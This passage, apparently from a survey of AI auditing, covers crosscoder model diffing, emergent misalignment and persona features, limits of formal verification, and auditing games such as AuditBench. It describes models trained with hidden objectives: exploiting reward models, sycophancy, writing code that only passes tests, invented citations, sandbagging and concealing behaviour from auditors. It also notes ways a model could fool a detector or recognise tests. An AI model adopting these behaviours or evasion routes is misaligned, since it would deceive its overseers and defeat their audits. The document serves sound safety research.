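One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 contributes only 0.04 to the base model's activation, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. Keeping the contribution adds 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the loss, while leaving it out adds an error of 0.04² = 0.0016. The loss is therefore lower when the crosscoder sets the base direction to zero, even though the base model has the feature.

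The other is decoupling, where a concept present in both models appears in the dictionary as a chat-only feature and a separate base-only one instead of a single shared feature. If each direction has a length of 1, the penalty is the same either way, so it doesn't discourage the split.

Minder and colleagues' fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in a batch, at a fixed average number per input. Training then no longer penalizes small contributions in themselves, and splitting a concept across several features uses up more of that fixed number. The team also devised a check called latent scaling, which finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best explains the base model's activations. If that multiple is almost as large as the one for the chat model, the feature isn't new.

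They compared the two designs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder with the penalty labelled chat-only failed the check, while most of the chat-only features from BatchTopK passed. One of these responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false.

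The researchers then tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the output still differed from the real chat model's. At the start of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, the score could not be used to tell which features closed more of the gap.

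Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Using all its features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, but using only the part it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. It also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an older one that now activates in different situations.

#### Small changes

An ordinary crosscoder has trouble when fine-tuning changes only something narrow. The change affects few activations, so the crosscoder gains more by spending its limited slots on features that both models use all the time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three alterations:

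- They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave the rest for differences.
- They add a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and they exclude the shared features from that prediction.
- They let each model answer 100,000 general prompts and run both models on all the answers, because the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to show in text that the fine-tuned model wrote.

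They tested this on 10 model organisms, models that researchers deliberately gave a known peculiarity. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. One played a game in which it had to hide the word "gold", and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The other six had learned to give harmful advice.

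For each organism, the researchers steered the model with the three features whose lengths differed most between the two models. They counted a success when both the steering results and the texts that most activated a feature linked it to the organism's peculiarity. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 organisms, a rival design on six, and ordinary BatchTopK on four or five (the study gives both figures). Adding the cake feature to the original model made it endorse the false baking advice. The cat feature was less convincing, because steering with it had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

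A method that is sensitive to differences may also report false ones. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. They measured each feature's relative length in the two models, with 0.5 meaning equal length. Every feature in the part reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This is reassuring, but identical copies are the easiest case. A harder test would compare a model with a version given some harmless extra training, because an examiner would then have to decide which real differences matter.

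#### Different architectures

New models often have a new architecture, so there is no earlier version to subtract. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, using a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Features in Llama's part cannot help reconstruct Qwen's activations, and vice versa. In a simulation where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

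Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. The researchers had expected to find something like this, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

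Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for choosing what to investigate. The results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two, so an auditor who trained one crosscoder could have missed it.

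### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It matters for model diffing because someone who had read all the training data would probably not have predicted the result.

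In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the car-advice model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains no malicious text to imitate. The researchers took this as a sign that training was drawing on something already in the model.

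To find out what the harmful fine-tuning had changed, they trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations on part of its original training data. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had grown. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.

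The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model the team examined. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, referred to a "bad boy persona" in that thinking, so a person reading it could have noticed the change without access to the internals.

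The feature comes from an SAE trained on ordinary text, so fine-tuning amplified it rather than creating it. An examiner who searched only for features missing from the original model could miss a change like this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. They also searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But text on those themes was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the responses or phrasing typical of a language model also seemed to matter.

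The OpenAI procedure requires a known fault, because the researchers chose features by their effect on a misalignment score. But they could then use the toxic persona feature they found to detect misalignment. It separated misaligned from aligned models among those they studied, and it sometimes signaled misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

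### Persona vectors

Developers who know which traits they want to avoid don't have to search a dictionary. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other, as in the simplest linear probe. Developers can use the resulting direction in several ways during further training.

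A developer can monitor a training run by measuring how far the activations move along the direction. The developer can also screen training data by comparing where an example answer and the model's usual answers fall along it. Suppose an example answer scores 5 for flattery and the model's usual answers score 2. Training on many such examples will probably make the model more flattering. This comparison can catch examples that look harmless to a model reading the text.

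The developer can also limit a trait by adding its direction to the activations during training. Suppose that fitting the data requires a flattery score of 5 and the model scores 2. Ordinary training would change the weights to raise the score by 3. If adding the direction raises the score by 3 instead, fitting the data no longer requires that change to the weights, so the model still scores 2 when the developer stops adding the direction.

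All of this works only for traits somebody has thought to describe, and a vector's meaning may change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors keep changing throughout a model's original training, though mostly early on, and that vectors from different checkpoints represent noticeably different versions of a trait. For "evil", the share of sadism grew at the beginning of training. A developer who extracts a vector once and reuses it much later may be measuring a slightly different version of the trait.

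### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most successes of model diffing come from models that researchers fine-tuned on a single subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such models are unusually easy to read. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the differences in activations.

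The averages still revealed the general subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, converting the difference into words produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?" An AI agent given these readings and five questions identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 questions and no readings.

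The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by favouring finance whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried, as expected. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, so the constant bias had been hurting their performance there. The third model had changed too much overall to give a clear result.

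Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the level for naming the subject. Mixing also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two. Somebody who wanted to hide what they had taught a model could presumably mix in unrelated text too.

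Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Training a model for a broader specialist field left traces of intermediate strength. The traces from narrow fine-tuning were strong enough to read even when the researchers compared the organisms with base models that had never had chat training.

This makes Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score hard to interpret, because its 10 organisms come from the same four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues studied Gemma's chat training, which is closer to what a developer would face, and the crosscoder's features left about 40% of the gap between the two models unexplained.

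## What can be proved from the parameters

Every method described so far leaves part of a large model unexplained, so an examiner who uses it still has to test the model. A mathematical proof about the parameters could also cover inputs that nobody has tried.

### What a clean test record establishes

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000, and smaller when p is higher. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. More generally, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n.

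This is a weak guarantee for a popular product. At 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the tester would need 3 billion clean tests.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A backdoor trigger that occurs in one in a billion ordinary prompts will almost certainly be missing from the tests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The tests have to be independent too, so ten rewordings of each of 1,000 prompts don't count as 10,000 tests.

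### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

To prove something about many inputs at once, an examiner can send a range of values through a network instead of a single value. Take the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

These are interval bounds. They are correct but loose, because the true range is 0 to 1. The calculation treats the two units separately, so it allows an output of 2, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bounds are tight enough to prove that the output never exceeds 3, but not to determine whether it ever exceeds 1.5. In a deep network, the looseness from each layer carries into the next and often grows until the final bound is useless.

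The examiner can remove the slack by considering two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the output again lies between 0 and 1. Exact verification extends this idea to larger networks, but each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

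In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking whether a given input violates a property takes a single run of the network. But no known method is fast for every network at finding such an input or proving that none exists, and most computer scientists believe no such method is possible.

Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks had 300 ReLU units each. They proved some of the required properties and found inputs that violated others. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual competition for verifiers, can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. A typical task is to prove that no small change to the pixels of one picture alters its label, and each picture needs its own proof. The largest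 language models have at least thousands of times as many parameters, and nobody has a comparably simple definition of the texts on which they should behave well.

### Proofs built from explanations

A general-purpose verifier doesn't require an understanding of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an understanding makes proofs shorter. The experiments used one-layer transformers without MLP layers, trained to output the largest number in a short list.

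If the lists consist of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 of them. Running the model on every list would prove its exact accuracy, but only by brute force. A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an argument based on how the model works, such as this one:

- The attention head puts most of its attention on the largest number.
- The head then raises the output score of whichever number it attends to.

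As an example with invented figures, suppose the largest number in a list gets at least 90% of the attention. Suppose also that full attention to the largest number would put its score at least 10 points ahead of every other score, and that full attention to any other number would put the largest number's score at most 20 points behind. The correct answer then leads by at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points, so the model is right on every such list. The examiner can confirm these figures from tables of 4,096 entries, one for each pair of numbers.

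For lists where the largest number is guaranteed only 60% of the attention, the same sum gives −2. The model may still answer those lists correctly, but they can't be counted in the proof. If the proof covers 15 million lists, the model's accuracy is at least 89%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network and calculates a worst-case bound. The explanation can come from any method, including parameter decomposition, and the bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long calculation, so the procedure can be used to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Wilson Wu and others later applied the procedure to networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of modular addition, and could not get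 a useful bound from earlier explanations of those networks.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves out many small, apparently random effects, and a proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer. If 100 effects each change a score by 0.1 in a random direction, their total is typically about 1, but the proof must allow for 10. More layers make this worse. The researchers also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the head copies numbers, even in this small model.

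### Estimates from the weights alone

Gross and colleagues suggested relaxing worst-case bounds to typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on such estimates and has described its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. ARC wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it will behave in a given way, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

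ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that probability by random testing would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total. But if the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the examiner needs a sound reason from inside the network for treating them as independent.

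ARC's "matching sampling principle" conjectures that every network has an explanation roughly the same size as its parameters, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can. The explanation is meant for the algorithm, and people may not be able to understand it.

ARC's ideal algorithm has to deduce its estimate, not generalise from examples. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, an initial analysis estimates its average output as 0, and the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm would adjust its estimate only for the 100 inputs it had checked, out of 1,048,576, and so estimate about 0.0001 until the network's structure provided a reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

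#### Random networks

According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating rare outputs before the team turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, as they are before training, with inputs drawn at random from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

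Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes this distribution by its cumulants and tracks them through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. At each weight matrix, the method calculates how the multiplication changes the cumulants. At each activation function, it approximates the resulting cumulants with a truncated series. The estimate is the average it computes for the last layer.

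The absolute-value network shows why averages alone are not enough. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, each of its two units has an average of about 0.399, so the output correctly averages 0.798. The output's true variance is 0.363, but treating the units as independent would give 0.682, because it ignores the covariance of −0.159 between them. That covariance is negative because one unit is always off when the other is on. An error in the variance doesn't affect this network's average output, but it would affect the averages after another nonlinear layer.

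For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the required error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper:

| Hidden layers | Result for networks 256 units wide |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic |
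| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when the method tracks cumulants up to the fourth order |

The method did especially well on rare events. On four-layer networks, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. A tester who made that many random runs would probably never see such an event.

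The theorem concerns the average error over random draws of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee the error for any particular network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, since nobody has optimised them for real hardware. More importantly, they rely on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

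#### The estimation contest

In 2026, ARC opened the problem to outsiders with a contest, which still used random networks. ARC wrote in its announcement that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models". The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers therefore made the second phase's networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions for that phase were due by 17 October.

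One first-phase entry, described in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), used no sampling. It tracked averages and covariances, approximated some third-order cumulants, and applied learned corrections. Its squared error was about four times that of an improved form of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 wrote the text of Pepper's report, which has not been peer reviewed.

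Reading the weights still made sampling more efficient. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published methods, describes an entry that first calculates which units are almost always on or almost always off. It handles those with simple formulas and uses its samples on the uncertain ones. This entry had the lowest error of any published method, but the teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, so their methods may have been different.

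ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, thinks that computational phenomena very probably have good explanations. But in *Returning to ARC*, he gives people a less than 50% chance of finding them for neural networks with reasonable resources. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He says that at present he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of mathematics problem, but can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

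### Rice's theorem and tool use

Rice's theorem, which came up in the white-box debate of 2023, rules out only a procedure that works for every program, including programs that may run forever. It does not make such predictions impossible.

A forward pass of a fixed network always finishes after a known number of steps, and a language model with a limited context has a finite number of possible inputs. An examiner could therefore, in principle, decide any precisely defined property of the model's outputs by trying every input. In practice nobody could finish, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. A cleverer method might reduce the computation for some properties and some networks, but cryptographic results show that finding some planted behaviour can be computationally infeasible.

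When a model acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results, the whole system can act as a general-purpose computer if it has unlimited time and storage. No procedure can then decide for every such system whether it will ever, for example, send a password to a stranger. Limits on time and memory make the question decidable in principle, but each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories.

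A proof about the model's weights doesn't cover the other programs, websites and people the model interacts with. If the examiner has proved that the model never issues a certain command on any input, that result holds at every step. But harm can come from a combination of permitted steps, such as reading a password in one and posting it on a public page in another. To rule this out, the proof has to cover both the model and a description of its surroundings, and the guarantee may not hold if that description is wrong.

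Test results carry over even less well, because the model's own actions affect which inputs it receives next. Even without this effect, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 per step would give a 26% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent steps.

### More than one valid explanation

Even in a very small network, an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one. For example, a unit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means "true". If 0 means "true", the same unit computes "or", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. The unit itself doesn't determine which reading is correct.

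In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in small networks trained on Boolean functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Paper Digest* (2026), they found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could match the same network in causal tests, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

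This doesn't weaken a compact proof, which only needs an explanation that leads to a valid bound. It is a more serious problem for someone who finds a harmless-looking circuit and concludes that the model is safe, because another circuit may produce the same outputs on the test inputs and different ones elsewhere. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers conditions for treating two interpretations as equivalent. These conditions can show that two interpretations differ only in wording, but an examiner who has found one interpretation may still not know about another that differs in substance.

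### Defining "safe"

A property must be stated exactly before anyone can prove it. For the aircraft networks, engineers could write down ranges of distance and speed and the advice the system should give within them. "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder to state exactly, because the same paragraph about a toxic gas may help an attacker or a factory safety officer.

Many rules that are easy to define are also easy to enforce without a proof. If a model must never print a particular password, a short program can check its answers and block the password. The program won't catch the password spelled backwards or hidden in the first letters of a poem. A proof about the exact password wouldn't rule out these disguises either, and nobody has a complete list of the disguises a better definition would have to include.

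ARC proposes using a second AI system, a catastrophe detector, to label each output as catastrophic or not. The goal would then be to establish that the model almost never produces an output that the detector labels catastrophic. This statement is mathematically exact once someone fixes the detector and the distribution of inputs, but its usefulness depends on how good the detector is. ARC points out that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, in which case the statement would be true but would not mean that the model was safe.

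An examiner could avoid defining safety by comparing a model with itself. For example, the examiner might try to prove that a model gives the same answer whether or not the prompt includes a sentence such as "A developer is watching." This claim is precise if it covers a fixed list of such sentences. However, the model might recognise a test from some other clue, and a model that behaves equally badly in both cases would satisfy the claim.

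## Experiments that compare inside access with outside testing

Nobody can yet prove much about a large model, so researchers measure by experiment how much inspection helps an auditor. An ordinary released model is of little use for this, because nobody knows all its flaws and so nobody can mark the auditor's answer. Researchers use an auditing game instead:

1. One group trains a model organism, a model with a known flaw, and keeps the flaw secret.
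2. Auditors investigate the model, each with a particular kind of access or set of tools.
3. The first group compares the auditors' answers with the flaw it planted.

If auditors who can read a network's internals succeed more often than auditors who can't, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their success rates measures how much that access helps. In practice, the groups usually differ in other ways too.

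### The game of March 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the game that later studies build on. The model organism was the one that puts chocolate into recipes. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF. The researchers first taught it about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The paper reports that the model also began to exploit errors that this training had never rewarded. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would therefore have missed the objective behind it.

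Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

The result favours inside access, but the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box information, not as part of a network's internals. Here it was unusually revealing, because it included documents about the errors that the model exploited, and a team could find those by searching the text. The winners also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attacks on the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the weights would have been enough without the data. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If exactly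 one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same misaligned model, without its training data, to auditing agents, which are AI models that run an investigation by themselves. Some of the agents had a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, even though the researchers had also kept the training data out of the autoencoder's training. Reading a model's internals can therefore sometimes replace searching its training data. This is the best evidence from these experiments that internals can reveal a hidden objective, though it comes from a single model with a flaw that researchers had trained into it.

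### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an agent and built 56 model organisms for it to investigate. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours:

- Towards users, a model may flatter them, agree with them when they are wrong, try to make them emotionally attached, become far more peppy as a conversation goes on, or give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.
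- In its opinions, it may favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, be sceptical of specific laws on AI, withhold information from users who might harm animals, defend the dignity of inanimate objects, or promote itself.
- In technical work, it may write code that passes only the given tests, invent citations about AI safety, leave exploitable loopholes in reward functions, or slip messages about AI welfare into text that it takes to be training data.

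The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker method (supervised fine-tuning) or a stronger one (KTO). Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

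The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in every configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

| Extra tool | Needs the internals | Success over all models |
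|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format, with scaffolding | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, where the model writes the user's next message, with scaffolding | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, where the agent writes the start of the model's answer, with scaffolding | No | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
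| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

"Scaffolding" here means that a second model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. The three scaffolded tools were the best of the 13 configurations, and none of them reads activations.

The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations in words. How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

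| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat only |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat only |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same as chat only, near 34% |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat only |

Only the first row shows a gain. Steering towards honesty scored about 11 points below chat in that setting, so the other four tools must have averaged roughly 51%, which is a real improvement. These tools sometimes helped the agent make a discovery. With chat alone, it identified the scepticism about AI laws in one of 16 runs. It did so in eight runs with an SAE, which displayed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it also did so in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded outside tools.

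The reverse also happened with the model that was kind only to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behavior, but scaffolded user sampling did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

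#### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce the right clue without helping the agent. For the model that writes code to fit the tests, the SAE displayed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty misled the agent, because steered models often generated false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

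Outside tools had the same problem. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, so a low score can result from the agent's limitations rather than the tool's. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might get more from the same readings.

#### Unequal help

The comparison with the best outside tools isn't quite fair to the inside tools. The limit of 25,000 tokens covers what the agent writes but not what its tools return, and a scaffolded tool includes a second model that writes prompts. Without that second model, the same outside tools did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also worked on the inside tools, filtering the output of the SAE and the oracles in several stages, but those tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts.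 An inside tool might have scored higher if a second model had chosen its prompts.

Text completion also benefits from how half the models were trained. These models learned from thousands of documents about their own behaviour, so they may simply write another one when they continue raw text. On these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest and largely vanished after the stronger training. In that hardest setting, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

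The researchers developed and tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession. Those 12 include six of the 14 models behind the rise from 40.2% to 46.9%. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted flaw, so an agent isn't penalized for always reporting one. The scores measure how often an agent finds the flaw, but they don't measure false alarms.

Outside testing doesn't always work better than inside access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

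### When the model's own explanation is false

A tool that uses a model's internals can appear to help when it has only prompted the model to say something that a good question would also have brought out. Steering, for example, requires access to the activations, but it gives the auditor another answer to read. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and describes an experiment designed to remove it.

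Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car from ten listed facts, such as its colour and year. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to add a true explanation of their decision. Another third learned to give a false one that names facts the rule doesn't use, and the rest learned no explanation.

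An auditing agent sees ten cases with the target model's decisions, and in some conditions it also sees one tool's output on those cases. The agent writes a rule, and a second model applies it to 90 new cases. The score is the share of the target's decisions on the new cases that the rule predicts correctly, and guessing would score about half.

| What the agent gets besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
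|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods did best, with Zhong and colleagues reporting gains of 3 to 5 percentage points. Results with the other inside tools were within a point or two of those with no tool.

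A gradient here is the rate at which the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores changes as one of the ten facts changes. If the rule uses the car's year and ignores its colour, the gradient should be large for the year and small for the colour. Relevance patching refines the same idea.

This is most useful when the agent has seen few decisions. Suppose all ten facts are yes-or-no and the rule uses only one of them. If the agent has seen three decisions, each irrelevant fact has a one in four chance of matching all three answers or being their exact opposite. About two of the nine irrelevant facts will therefore fit as well as the real one, and a gradient can be used to distinguish them from it. With ten decisions, the chance for each irrelevant fact drops to about one in 500. In the experiment, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the agent saw three decisions from models that gave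 no explanation or a false one, and the lead narrowed as the agent saw more decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any inside reading can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information, in nats, that the reading gives about the model's decision in a new case, beyond what the auditor knows from the observed decisions, the explanation and the case itself. If I is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most 10 points. If the explanation already gives the model's whole rule accurately, I is zero and no inside tool can add anything.

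To see why most tools failed, the researchers examined what made each tool's scores for the facts vary. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% in the logit lens's. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens was detecting that the text mentioned a car's colour, not whether colour mattered to the decision.

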